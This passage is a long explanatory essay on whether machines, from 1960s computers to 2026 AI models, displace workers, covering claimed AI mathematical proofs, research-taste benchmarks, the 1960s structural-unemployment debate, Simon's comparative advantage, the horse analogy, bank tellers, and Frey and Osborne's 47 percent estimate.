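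It lasted six months. More counterexamples appeared in that time, and *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (2026) collects several of them. Then, on November 23, Anthropic published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. One consequence is that the permanent, a number calculated from a table much like the determinant taught in linear algebra, is hard to compute. Over ordinary numbers, any method that uses only additions and multiplications needs a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. A proof of this has to rule out every possible method, so nobody can find one by testing examples. According to *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026), an internal version of Claude found the proof, wrote the 70-page paper and translated the argument into about 73,000 lines of Lean, a language in which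 a computer can check each step. Anthropic's researchers helped with the presentation.

A person contributed much more to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced three days earlier. The hypothesis, from 1859, limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of the work. Alpöge had noticed two ideas working together in a simplified setting, and he steered the search to a full-scale problem that resembled it. From there Claude "far outpaced" him. The proof chains together many copies of a standard construction called a theta lift, and Claude suggested using the square root of *X* copies for a sum of length *X*.

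The proof takes up 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it within a day using several checking programs (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and forecasters on Metaculus still expected to wait until about 2035. Unlike Simon, who had expected machines to prove theorems decades before they did, these forecasters overestimated the wait by years.

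Some inventions outside mathematics are just as easy to check. HAWK was a candidate American standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reported that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. The model had worked with one researcher for 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000.

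Drugs take far longer to judge. Insilico Medicine used AI to identify a protein involved in a fatal kind of lung scarring and to design a molecule, rentosertib, that blocks the protein. Chemists made and tested the candidates, and doctors ran the trials. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, those on the highest dose gained some lung capacity while those on a placebo lost a little. The result is encouraging, but the trial was far too small to show that the drug works, and the first patient in a Phase 3 trial received a dose only in September 2026. The AI has invented something new, but no one will know for a few years whether it is valuable.

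American, British and European patent law still accepts only humans as inventors. Guidance the US Patent Office issued in November 2025 treats AI as a tool, so a person must have conceived the invention.

The claim that machines cannot originate anything accurately described what machines did for a long time, although Lovelace's reasoning for it was faulty from the start. It is no longer true. Frey and Osborne expected their version to hold for decades, but it held for only about ten years. Someone could still object that the models only recombine what people had written, since most of the ingredients of the unit distance proof were already in the literature. But the same is true of most human mathematics, as Turing pointed out.

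### Jobs for the people who make the machines

Whether or not creative work can be automated, making machines cannot provide jobs for all the workers they displace. The journalist Henry Hazlitt, who was not opposed to machines, explained why in *Economics in One Lesson* in 1946. A clothing manufacturer buys a machine to save on wages. If making the machine took as much in wages as it saved, the manufacturer would have no reason to buy it. Any other replacement jobs have to come from elsewhere, such as producing what people buy with the money saved.

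Inventors are an even smaller group than machine builders, because a thing only has to be invented once. A factory that sells twice as many robots may need more assemblers, but it can use the same design.

According to National Science Foundation counts, scientists and engineers in research and development made up about two-thirds of one percent of the American labour force in the mid-1960s and around one percent by the early 2020s, on a slightly different definition. That is roughly 600,000 more researchers than if the share had stayed the same, but only about a tenth of the number of jobs American factories lost between 1990 and 2010.

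The argument looks better with a wider definition of inventor. In 2023, a little over five million Americans worked in computer and mathematical occupations, about 3.5 percent of all jobs, and most of them wrote or maintained software. Hardly any of these jobs existed in 1960. They are probably the best example of machines creating work for the people who make them. But few went to laid-off factory workers, because employers mostly hired young graduates.

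The claim therefore failed, and it would have failed even if no machine had ever invented anything. Machines have since begun to do this work too. Broady and colleagues note that most developers at the music company Spotify no longer need to write code, only to review what AI writes. That could reduce the number of programmers, or increase it if cheap software leads firms to want much more software.

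### Who picks the problem?

OpenAI ended its announcement of the unit distance result by saying that "People choose the problems that matter". This was accurate in 2026. AI was working on problems posed by people such as Riemann, Erdős and Valiant, and managers at Insilico had chosen to work on lung disease. Daniel Litt, one of the nine who wrote about the unit distance proof, observed that a mathematician picks a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply, while the best independent work by AI had come from going through whole lists of problems.

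Although people did the choosing, machines may also have been able to. The unit distance model did not choose its question, but it did choose whether to focus on proving or refuting Erdős's conjecture, a choice that most experts got wrong. Erdős and most of his successors believed the conjecture, so they probably spent more effort trying to prove it than to refute it. Shankar noted that most of the model's reasoning went into looking for a counterexample.

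Choosing an experiment is a similar, fairly small decision, and models have become good at it. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) tested models on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent did the programming. For comparison, the researchers recruited 24 people with experience in the relevant fields, some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and paid them to read up on the topic for 4 to 16 hours first. At least two experts attempted each problem, with the same computing budget and coding agent as the model. Claude Opus 5.5 used its computing budget 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempts, and the models' efficiency had been doubling about every three months.

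The experts were not allowed to use AI to design experiments, so the result does not show whether a model beats an expert who uses one. But the model and the experts did the same task, and the best of several human attempts is a demanding standard.

Judging whole research proposals is harder for models. In August 2026 Baig, Joren and Benton published *TASTE*, a test in which a model reads two proposals for AI safety research and picks the better one. The best model agreed with the experts' verdict on about 55 of 92 pairs (60 percent), against an estimated 77 percent for people. Random guessing would match the experts on 46 pairs, give or take five, so even the best model did not clearly beat chance. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models that November, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

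Other studies found much the same difference. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their research proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models often chose the same topics and methods as the scientists but seldom the same concrete approach. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI rated them below the published work, especially on their chances of success. They gave the lowest ratings to ideas that no human paper shared, so those were probably weak ideas rather than missed opportunities. In *rTaste* (2026), agents read a new paper and proposed cheap follow-up experiments. Some of the proposals were not obvious, but the agents were worse at judging their own proposals than at making them. In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), 14 models choosing between two ways to continue a research project picked the better one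 about 51 percent of the time.

One explanation is that models learn best when they get quick feedback on whether they were right. Proof checkers provide this for theorems and measured scores provide it for experiments, but there is no quick check for a proposal that might take five years to succeed. If this is the reason, the weakness may last a good while, though the same reasoning would have suggested in 2013 that machines could never learn to tell a good joke.

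Some of these tests may measure the wrong thing. *TASTE* rewards a model for agreeing with experts, so a model with better judgement than the experts would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) therefore did not treat the directions that human authors had chosen as correct answers, and only recorded how often models preferred something else. Different models sometimes preferred the same alternative, but the test cannot show whether this reflects a shared blind spot or a shared insight. The experts in *IdeaTaste* could at least compare the proposals on their merits, though they too were guessing which would succeed.

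However good models become, people may go on choosing the questions because they pay for the answers and have to live with them, just as a client tells an architect what to build without being the better designer. But this would be little comfort to inventors, because choosing questions takes far fewer people than solving them. Alpöge chose the direction that led to a proof thousands of mathematicians had wanted, and he needed only Claude to finish it.

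Mathematicians may find more work in understanding the answers. After the Riemann proof, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). Tao had argued that summer that his profession should give less credit for being first to a proof and more for explaining it.

It is still unclear whether machines can choose good questions. Gowers expects them to become good at it soon, but a question is harder to test than an answer. Lean's checkers confirmed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a day, but mathematicians took decades to find out how much depended on Riemann's question. Nobody would know yet if a model had asked an equally good question in 2026.

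## Were machines to blame when unemployment rose?

When the Korean War ended in 1953, about 3 percent of American workers were unemployed. Over the next ten years the rate fell after each recession, but never as far as it had the time before. It was 4.3 percent in the good year of 1957 and 5.6 percent in the autumn of 1963. Computers entered offices and factories in the same years, and many people concluded that they had caused the rise in unemployment.

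### The case against the machines

The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution noted that productivity had grown by more than 3.5 percent a year from 1961 to 1963, well above its historical average, while unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5 percent. The committee concluded from these figures that machines were gaining abilities faster than many people could keep up, and that this was the underlying cause of the unemployment.

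"The Triple Revolution," a 1964 memorandum, estimated that more than eight million Americans without jobs wanted one. The official count of four million unemployed left out people who had given up looking. The memorandum also said that private industry, by its own efforts, had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs added between 1957 and 1962.

The economist Ben Seligman, who signed the memorandum, explained in Commentary where the other jobs had come from. Governments had hired 46 percent of the new workers directly and paid for another 19 percent through their purchases. Nonprofit institutions accounted for 16 percent, and part-time jobs in private firms for 14 percent. Seligman's point was that a laid-off car worker could not become a teacher. But public jobs are still jobs, so this breakdown is an odd way to look for a shortage of work.

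Seligman also expected higher spending to fail, and he compared the government's tax cut to trying to melt Antarctica with a match. Car, steel, clothing and food-processing firms were losing workers in mature markets, and he doubted that they could ever sell enough extra goods to hire those workers back. Total output had recently grown by as much as 6 percent in a year without helping the displaced, the young or the unskilled.

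Another signer was the socialist writer Michael Harrington, best known for a book on American poverty. In *The Statues of Daedalus*, Harrington (1965) collected examples of automation, such as ten men who could make as many engine blocks as 400 had made ten years earlier. He believed that American industry had broken through a technological barrier in the mid-1950s, because goods-producing industries other than farming had lost 300,000 jobs between 1957 and 1963 while increasing their output. But 1957 was the top of a boom, and many factories still had idle capacity in 1963, so some of those jobs would have been lost without any new machines.

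### Bell's arithmetic

In his reply in The New York Review of Books, Daniel Bell estimated that productivity growth of 3 percent, in a labour force of 70 million, required about two million new jobs a year. He expected another 1.5 million people a year to join the labour force as the children of the baby boom grew up. By his figures, the economy needed about 3.5 million new jobs a year to keep unemployment where it was.

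That is 5 percent of 70 million, though Bell put the necessary growth in output at 4.5 percent. More careful figures from the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress explain most of the difference. Productivity grew by 2.8 percent a year once government workers were included, and the labour force was about to grow by 1.9 percent. Average working hours were falling by 0.3 or 0.4 percent a year, which spread the same work over slightly more people. Output therefore had to grow by about 4.4 percent a year.

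Seligman had done nearly the same calculation. He took 60 million private workers and productivity growth of 3.6 percent, which gave him 2.1 million jobs a year, and then added 1.5 million for young people. He and Bell agreed on the size of the gap but not on why the economy had failed to fill it. They couldn't settle that from the arithmetic, because unemployment rises whenever output grows too slowly to match growth in productivity and the labour force, whether output has slowed down or productivity has sped up.

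Bell and the commission looked at how growth in output and the labour force had changed. Output grew by 5.2 percent a year from 1947 to 1953 and by 2.4 percent from 1953 to 1960, while growth in the labour force rose from about 1 percent to 1.5 percent. The commission calculated that an extra 0.4 percentage points of growth a year would have stopped unemployment from rising after 1953. Bell blamed the Eisenhower administration for preferring stable prices to growth.

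Productivity had accelerated less than the memorandum suggested. It grew by about 2 percent a year before 1947 and 3 percent afterwards, but farms accounted for much of the improvement, because people with little to do there had left for better-paid work in factories. In manufacturing, where the automatic machines were, Bell put the postwar rate at only 2.5 percent. The years 1961 to 1963 were also a poor sample because they followed a recession, and output per hour usually jumps in a recovery as firms make fuller use of the staff they have kept.

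Data from later decades are stronger evidence against the memorandum. After 1973, productivity growth fell to roughly half its postwar rate, but unemployment was higher on average over the next two decades than in the 1960s. If fast productivity growth were the main cause of unemployment, unemployment should have been lower.

### Solow's test

Robert Solow, who later won the Nobel prize for his work on economic growth, never accepted that machines were to blame when unemployment rose. In a July 1962 article that Technology Review reprinted as *52 Years Ago* (2014), he agreed that a new machine can make a skill worthless after someone has spent a lifetime learning it. He wanted society to bear part of the loss, but he called such cases "problems of adjustment, not of catastrophe".

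In lectures in Stockholm in 1964, Solow tested the structuralists' claim that the higher unemployment was *structural*, meaning that changes in the structure of the economy had caused it. New machines affect some skills and places more than others, so if they were responsible, unemployment should have risen much more among the unskilled than among managers, and more in some regions than in others. A general shortage of spending would instead raise unemployment almost everywhere, in roughly the old proportions.

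According to Bell's summary, Solow found that unemployment varied no more between regions in 1960 than in 1950. The proportions of unemployment across occupations and industries had not changed either. Unskilled workers had much higher unemployment than other people, but they always had, so this could not explain why the total had risen.

The commission explained this steady inequality by comparing the labour market to a line of workers from which employers pick the ones they like best. Employers often choose by schooling, whether or not the job needs it, and sometimes by race. When spending is weak they stop early, and the people at the back stay unemployed even if no machine has touched their work. This explanation also implies that people at the back should gain most when spending recovers, and in 1965 they did:

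| Schooling | Unemployment before | Unemployment after |
|---|---|---|
| Eight years or less | 7.6 percent | 5.9 percent |
| High school only | 4.8 percent | 4.1 percent |
| College degree | 1.5 percent | 1.4 percent |

Charles Killingsworth, the leading structuralist, thought his opponents had tested the wrong claim. In *Structural unemployment without quotation marks*, Killingsworth (1979) complained in particular about a 1961 congressional study which assumed that structural unemployment had begun suddenly in 1957 and that there was enough spending at the time. No structuralist had said either. He claimed that demand had been shifting gradually from poorly educated to well-educated workers since the Second World War, and pointed out that unemployment had risen among the poorly educated and fallen among the well-educated.

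He also distrusted the statistics on unemployment by occupation, with some reason. Statisticians classify unemployed people by their last job, so a miner who becomes a janitor and is then laid off counts as an unemployed janitor. This weakens the part of Solow's test that dealt with occupations. The regional part is harder to dismiss, because people change occupations more easily than they change regions.

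Donald Michael, whose writings had spread the word "cybernation", made a different objection in a letter to The New York Review of Books, arguing that national averages would hide the effects of a technology that was still new. He quoted the labor secretary's remark that a man with one foot on a hot stove and the other in a freezer is, on average, comfortable. Michael was right that a test in the early 1960s could show only what computers had done so far. But the memorandum's signers had blamed machines for the unemployment of the time, and the test was a fair check of that claim.

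### The tax cut and the war

Congress cut taxes early in 1964, when unemployment was 5.4 percent. Unemployment fell to 4.1 percent by the end of 1965 and reached 3.4 percent in 1968 and 1969, while employers kept buying computers. *The Rigidity of Wages and the Persistence of Unemployment* (Hall, 1975) describes the change as six slack years in the labour market followed by seven tight ones.

The Vietnam War makes this less conclusive than it looks. In the figures then available, unemployment fell by 2.1 points to a low of 3.3 percent, but Killingsworth estimated that 1.6 points of the fall in unemployment had nothing to do with the tax cut. He attributed 0.9 points to the draft and to young men enrolling in college during the war, 0.5 to training and work programmes whose members the government had begun to count as employed, and 0.2 to other changes in definitions. By his estimate, unemployment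 would otherwise have fallen by only half a point, to about 4.9 percent.

His correction is useful, but it mostly concerns people who were no longer counted as unemployed and does not explain the new jobs. Civilian employment rose from about 69 million in 1964 to 78 million in 1969, far more than the programmes could account for. Killingsworth himself noted that defence industries supplied about half the new blue-collar jobs between 1965 and 1968. War orders are a form of spending, so this supports Bell's view that factories would hire again if someone bought enough of what they made. It is weaker evidence that a peacetime government would do the buying.

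Michael had asked whether America could have full employment without a war. In his reply in The New York Review of Books, Bell listed West Germany, France, Britain, Japan and several smaller countries that had managed it for ten years and also had labour shortages. Harrington thought Europe's consumer boom had come later than America's, and that Europe would have the same troubles when it ended. European unemployment did rise after 1973, to around 10 percent in the mid-1980s. But productivity growth had slowed there too, so Harrington was right that unemployment would rise but probably wrong about why.

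A third explanation was the minimum wage, which a University of Chicago economist blamed in a May 1965 lecture. The university later reprinted the lecture as *Don't Fear Automation…Fear the Minimum Wage*. The minimum wage rose in 1967 and again in 1968, while unemployment continued to fall. It may still have kept some teenagers out of work, but it cannot have been the main cause of high unemployment.

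### What the structuralists got right

In October 1963 the chairman of the president's Council of Economic Advisers told senators that a tax cut alone could bring unemployment down to 4 percent. In July 1978, when unemployment was almost the same as in 1963, a later chairman said that the government had to attack specific structural problems. Killingsworth noted the contrast with satisfaction. He had warned in the 1960s that relying heavily on spending would cause shortages of skilled workers, and so inflation, before unemployment reached 4 percent. Unemployment fell further than he expected, but inflation rose from under 2 percent in 1965 to over 5 percent in 1969.

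Wassily Leontief also saw this weakness. Reviewing the commission's report in The New York Review of Books, he asked how a government could stop rising wages and prices from using up the extra spending before it created jobs, and complained that the commission had not raised the question. In the 1970s, inflation became the main obstacle to the policy that Bell and the commission recommended.

Killingsworth's structural unemployment covered jobs lost to automation, but also those lost because industries moved away or customers' tastes changed. Someone can therefore accept his whole argument and still think that automation caused only a small part of the unemployment.

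The structuralists' fears about factories held up better over the long run. Officials projected for the commission that manufacturing employment would rise from 17.3 million in 1964 to 19.7 million in 1975, but the actual 1975 figure was about 16.9 million. Although 1975 was a recession year, manufacturing employed slightly fewer people than projected even at its peak in 1979. It lost about a third of its jobs between 1990 and 2010, partly to machines and partly to imports. Total employment in 1975, by contrast, came within three million of the projected 88.7 million, even though unemployment was 8.5 percent. Other employers, mostly in services, had added far more jobs than factories lost.

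The memorandum was also right, for one large group, that the unemployment rate misses people who stop looking for work. In the early 1960s about 97 percent of American men aged 25 to 54 had a job or were looking for one, compared with only about 89 percent by the 2020s. Economists disagree about how much of this decline was due to machines, imports, disability benefits or prison records. The memorandum was wrong about the labour force as a whole, which grew as a share of the adult population until about 2000 because so many women took jobs.

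### After 1982 and after 2008

By the 1970s most academic economists considered the matter closed. Rough Type's *Technological unemployment, then and now* quotes Lawrence Summers, later treasury secretary, recalling that as a student at MIT he learned to see the debate as one between "smart people" like Solow and "stupid people", mostly sociologists. That was unfair to sociologists such as Bell.

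People blamed machines again in the next bad recession. Leontief had revived the argument in 1979, and unemployment reached 10.8 percent at the end of 1982, a year after IBM began selling its personal computer. According to the Cato Institute, the National Academy of Engineering held a symposium on technology and unemployment in 1983 and chose Leontief to give the keynote speech. But the Federal Reserve had pushed interest rates close to 20 percent to stop inflation, which is enough to explain the slump. Once rates came down, employment grew by almost 18 million between 1982 and 1989, and unemployment fell to about 5 percent. By then a National Academies panel was arguing that the country needed to adopt new technology quickly to keep its jobs, because foreign competition had increased.

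After the 2008 financial crisis, unemployment reached 10 percent, and it was still close to 8 percent in 2012. In their 2011 book *Race Against the Machine*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee argued that technology was advancing faster than many workers' skills and was one reason jobs were so slow to return. Productivity grew unusually slowly in the 2010s, which is hard to reconcile with machines rapidly replacing workers. Unemployment then fell to 3.5 percent in 2019 and, after the pandemic, to 3.4 percent in 2023, as low as in 1969.

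The argument that machines caused unemployment failed in much the same way each time. A recession raised unemployment when new machines were visible, and people mistakenly blamed the machines. Brynjolfsson and McAfee's version was the most careful because they blamed machines for only part of the problem, and the falling share of men in the labour force gives it some support.

### Unemployment and AI in 2026

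The 1964 argument started from high unemployment, which the United States did not have in late 2026. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reported that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, but the unemployment rate still fell to 4.0 percent because 178,000 people left the labour force. The labour force had shrunk by a million over the year.

Carl Weinberg, an economist Rainey quoted, thought the country was at or near full employment and that employers were running out of people to hire. But employers who cannot find workers normally offer higher pay, and hourly pay had risen 3 percent in a year when prices rose 3.7 percent. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) gave high interest rates and inflation as reasons for the weak hiring. People may also have left the labour force because they had retired,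 left the country or given up looking for work, and the monthly totals do not separate these groups.

Some employers do blame AI for layoffs. Suppose a count of company announcements found 200,000 such layoffs over three and a half years. American employers lay off about 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so that would be roughly 0.3 percent of all layoffs over the period. A company's stated reason is also weak evidence, because investors would rather hear about AI than about poor sales. But the count would miss firms that stopped hiring, which may be a more common response to AI than layoffs.

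In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used monthly records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations in five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up, then followed employment in each group from November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared.

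Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent, and by 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of young workers in the other jobs (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the gap had been 15 percent. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

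Most of the decline came from firms hiring fewer young people rather than from more of them leaving. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to do tasks for them. Employment held steady or rose in occupations where people use it mainly to help with their own work.

Solow had looked for this kind of unevenness in 1964 and not found it. By his test, its presence meant that something other than a general shortage of spending was at work. But the test can show only that unemployment or employment has become lopsided, not why.

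Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, give the best reason for caution. They measured how much further employment had fallen in exposed industries than in others for workers aged 22 to 24, then subtracted the same figure for workers aged 35 to 44. In government records, the difference was about 16 percent by the end of 2025. The same calculation gave about 15 percent for the 2001 recession and about 18 percent for the 2008 recession, long before generative AI existed. Employers seem to cut back on beginners in office jobs whenever they are nervous.

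The comparison does not rule out AI as a cause, because the earlier episodes were recessions and there was none between 2023 and 2025. Older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in those recessions, but this time they seem to have kept theirs. Meng and Chen also found that the recent gap was larger than in most past periods without a downturn. In a separate household survey, though, their estimate fell from about 12 percent to 2 percent, which was not distinguishable from zero, when they gave small occupations and states the same weight as large ones.

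Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. They acknowledge that exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged somewhat around the pandemic, before ChatGPT, and that the gap shrinks when they compare occupations with similar education levels. They also found a larger gap in ADP's records than in national surveys. The obvious alternative explanation is the rise in interest rates in 2022 and 2023, which hit technology firms that had hired too many people during the pandemic. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and that it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. This makes interest rates a less likely explanation, although Meng and Chen could not rule them out.

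A better method would be to compare firms that use AI with similar firms that do not. The results so far conflict. Meng and Chen cite one American study in which firms that adopted AI slowed their hiring of juniors, and another in which firms that adopted a coding assistant hired more junior software engineers. Researchers in Denmark found no decline among young workers that they could trace to adoption. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a British study in which firms with high exposure to AI hired fewer people, especially juniors. Differences between adopters and other firms are also hard to interpret, because firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that are growing fast or already planning to cut staff may be more likely to do so.

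## Why did jobs survive machines that could do much of the work?

In 1960 Herbert Simon expected most people to go on working even after computers could do any job in an organisation, because of comparative advantage. Langlois gives the example of a manager who is better than a secretary at both managing and secretarial work. The firm still gives the secretary the typing, because the manager would have to spend time on it that could go to managing. In Simon's argument, the computer is in the manager's position and people are in the secretary's. *What have computers to do with management?*, a 1959 RAND Corporation paper, made the similar point that once programmers had solved the technical problems, firms would choose between a person and a computer mainly on economic grounds.

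### Bookkeepers and stenographers

In Simon's example, computers were a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic, but only a hundred times faster than stenographers, who took down speech in shorthand and typed it up. He expected firms to employ fewer bookkeepers per thousand employees and more stenographers, even though the computer was better at both jobs.

An hour of computer time can replace a thousand hours of bookkeeping or a hundred hours of dictation. A firm that uses the hour for dictation saves a hundred hours of work but must still pay for a thousand hours of bookkeeping. As long as computer time is scarce, the firm does better to use the computer for bookkeeping and leave dictation to people.

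Over the next twenty years, employment in both jobs moved in the opposite direction to Simon's forecast. The 1960 census counted a little over 900,000 bookkeepers in the United States and somewhat under 300,000 stenographers, or about 14 and 4 of every thousand workers. By 1980 there were nearly two million bookkeepers, about 19 per thousand, and fewer than 100,000 stenographers, less than one per thousand. His forecast for stenographers never came true, but bookkeeping did eventually shrink as he expected, to about 1.5 million clerks in 2023, or 10 per thousand.

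Stenographers had an even stronger comparative advantage over computers than Simon had assumed, because computers of the 1960s and 1970s could not take dictation at all. But dictating machines offered a cheaper alternative to stenographers, since a manager could record a letter for a typist to type later. After that, managers began to type their own letters. Simon had compared people only with computers and left out every other way of getting the work done. Bookkeepers did more than arithmetic, and a growing economy gave them many more transactions to record.

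On a more generous reading, Simon used "stenographers" to mean everyone who handled an executive's paperwork. The number of secretaries did grow, from about 1.5 million in 1960 to nearly four million in 1980, before personal computers began to reduce it. Simon's principle held up either way, because it doesn't depend on whether he guessed the right two jobs.

### The price of a horse's work

Comparative advantage determines who does which work. It does not guarantee that the work pays enough to live on.

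Comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage. In an example using Simon's ratios, an hour of computer time costs $500 and does a hundred hours of dictation, so no firm will pay a stenographer more than $5 an hour. If the price of computer time falls to $50, the limit falls to 50 cents. The stenographer still has a comparative advantage in dictation but cannot live on the wage. Cheap computers would also make some goods cheaper, which would partly offset the lower wage, but they would not necessarily make land or food cheaper.

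Machines did replace horses, Wassily Leontief's example. He imagined a commission in 1907 forecasting steady growth for horses, and its forecast would have looked right for about ten years. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules around 1918 and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull ploughs as well as before. The economic historian Gregory Clark has pointed out that there was always some wage at which every working horse could have kept its job, but that this wage would not have paid for its feed. Feed was expensive because growing it took up about a quarter of American cropland in the 1910s. Farmers who bought tractors could use that land for something else, so they stopped breeding replacement horses.

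Leontief argued that machines could replace workers as engines had replaced horses. Farm horses did one job, pulling things, and engines took over almost all of it. Unlike horses, people whose work machines took over could usually learn to do something else. People can also own machines or vote for politicians who will tax the owners. Leontief's argument therefore remains undecided while there is still plenty that machines cannot do. His narrower point, that a worker can be employable in principle and still not earn a living, held up.

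### Why the cash machine did not finish off the teller

Most machines take over some of the tasks in an occupation. Economists have a simple formula for what happens to the rest, and Frey and Osborne adapted it for their study:

Output = (S + C)^(1−β) × N^β

Here S is labour in tasks that computers can do, C is the work that computers do, N is labour in all other tasks, and β is between 0 and 1. C is added to S, so a computer can replace a worker who does S tasks. N multiplies the result, so more computers make workers in the other tasks more productive.

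If β is one half and S + C and N both equal 100, output is 100. If cheap computers then raise S + C to 400, output doubles to 200. The extra output from one more unit of N also doubles, from 0.5 to 1, while the extra output from one more unit of S halves, from 0.5 to 0.25. Computers therefore lower the pay of the people in S, who do what computers do, and raise the pay of the people in N. If computers could do all the tasks in N too, the formula would no longer describe the economy.

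Cash machines could do only part of a bank teller's job. David Autor reported that the number of American tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, although banks quadrupled the number of cash machines to about 400,000 between 1995 and 2010. The average city branch had over a third fewer tellers in 2004 than in 1988. This made branches cheaper to run, and new laws also let banks expand, so the number of city branches rose by over 40 percent. Two-thirds of the tellers per branch in 1.4 times as many branches is about 93 percent of the original number, so the two changes nearly cancelled out. The remaining tellers spent less time counting money and more time selling credit cards and loans.

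This lasted while the number of branches grew. Once customers banked by phone, banks closed branches, and by 2023 there were only about 350,000 tellers.

In a 1965 essay for The New York Review of Books, Daniel Bell wrote that electronic equipment would probably not throw many bank employees out of work, because banking was still growing. His main evidence was a survey of federal employees, which found that computers had displaced only 1,628 people, about one in 800, and that about thirty of them had lost their jobs. The agencies reassigned 77 percent of the displaced at the same level, which leaves about 340 people whom Bell did not account for. Some may have taken a lower grade, retired or quit.

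The survey also counted only people who already had jobs. An agency that buys a computer and then hires 500 fewer clerks over the next few years displaces nobody by this measure. Bell conceded that growing industries would add fewer jobs because of automation. The survey supports his claim that machines need not cause layoffs, but it cannot show how many more jobs there would have been without the computers.

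He also gave car making as an example of an industry that was not growing. Union economists claimed that car makers produced as many cars in 1963 as in 1955 with 17 percent fewer workers. That implies output per worker rose by about 2.4 percent a year, which was an ordinary rate. Workers lost jobs because Americans were not buying more cars.

No industry can rely on growing demand to preserve jobs forever. Adam Smith described ten men who together made about 48,000 pins a day. Langlois cites a 1980 estimate that one person minding 24 machines could make about six million a day. To keep as many people making pins, the world would have had to buy about 1,250 times as many, and people can use only so many pins. In a 2022 review of occupations at risk, the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised the possibility of a similar limit for warehouse jobs. Automation may lower prices and so increase online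 shopping, which could keep total warehouse employment growing even as each warehouse needs fewer people. Once online shopping stops growing, further automation would cut jobs.

New tasks are the other source of work. Langlois notes that automatic telephone exchanges replaced operators but needed technicians and later programmers. *Automation report from 1958* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2022) describes an early government report on computers and clerical workers that included a section on programmers and correctly predicted that data processing would create jobs. Autor and three colleagues estimated that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940, though some of those titles had nothing to do with machines.

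New jobs can disappear as well. By the Bureau's figures, which come from two slightly different series, the United States had about 529,000 computer programmers in 1999 and 250,000 in 2018. Some of them probably became "software developers", a title that was growing fast. Still, the occupation that the 1958 report had rightly called promising lost about half its members before any AI model could write a decent program.

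### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 percent

Frey and Osborne tried to identify the occupations that machines could take over completely. With machine-learning researchers, they chose the 70 occupations they felt most confident about and read their descriptions in O*NET, a US Labor Department database. They labeled an occupation 1 if they judged that state-of-the-art equipment could do all its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, counted 37 occupations labeled 1, including taxi drivers, dishwashers, cashiers and accountants.

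Frey and Osborne then took nine O*NET scores for each occupation: three for dexterity or cramped working conditions, two for creativity, and four for social skills such as persuasion. They used the 70 labelled examples to train a classifier, a program that learns to sort new cases by their resemblance to old ones. For each occupation the classifier produced a number *f*, which they turned into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*f*)), so an *f* of 0 gives 50 percent and an *f* of 2 gives 88 percent.

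They ran the classifier on all 702 occupations for which they had data. High-risk occupations, those with at least a 70 percent probability of automation, employed 47 percent of American workers in 2010. Another 19 percent worked in medium-risk occupations and 33 percent in low-risk ones.

"The Future of Employment" tested its classifier by training it on half of the labelled occupations and having it rate the other half, repeating this a hundred times with different halves. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, the classifier rated the first as more automatable about 89 percent of the time. This shows only that the classifier had learned the opinions of the people who labelled the occupations at the workshop, not that the forecast was accurate. If they were wrong about accountants, a classifier that reproduced their labels perfectly would be wrong about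 accountants too.

Frey and Osborne were probably wrong about accountants. Coelli and Borland point out that the O*NET description of the job includes interviewing workers, advising managers and designing record-keeping systems. They also object to assuming that enough data is available, because gathering the information is a large part of many skilled jobs. Frey and Osborne called manual dexterity an obstacle to automation, but they tended to assign higher probabilities of automation to occupations that needed more of it.

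The 70 percent cut-off behind the 47 percent figure was also arbitrary. When Coelli and Borland lowered it to 50 percent, 64 percent of employees counted as high risk, and when they raised it to 90 percent, 31 percent did.

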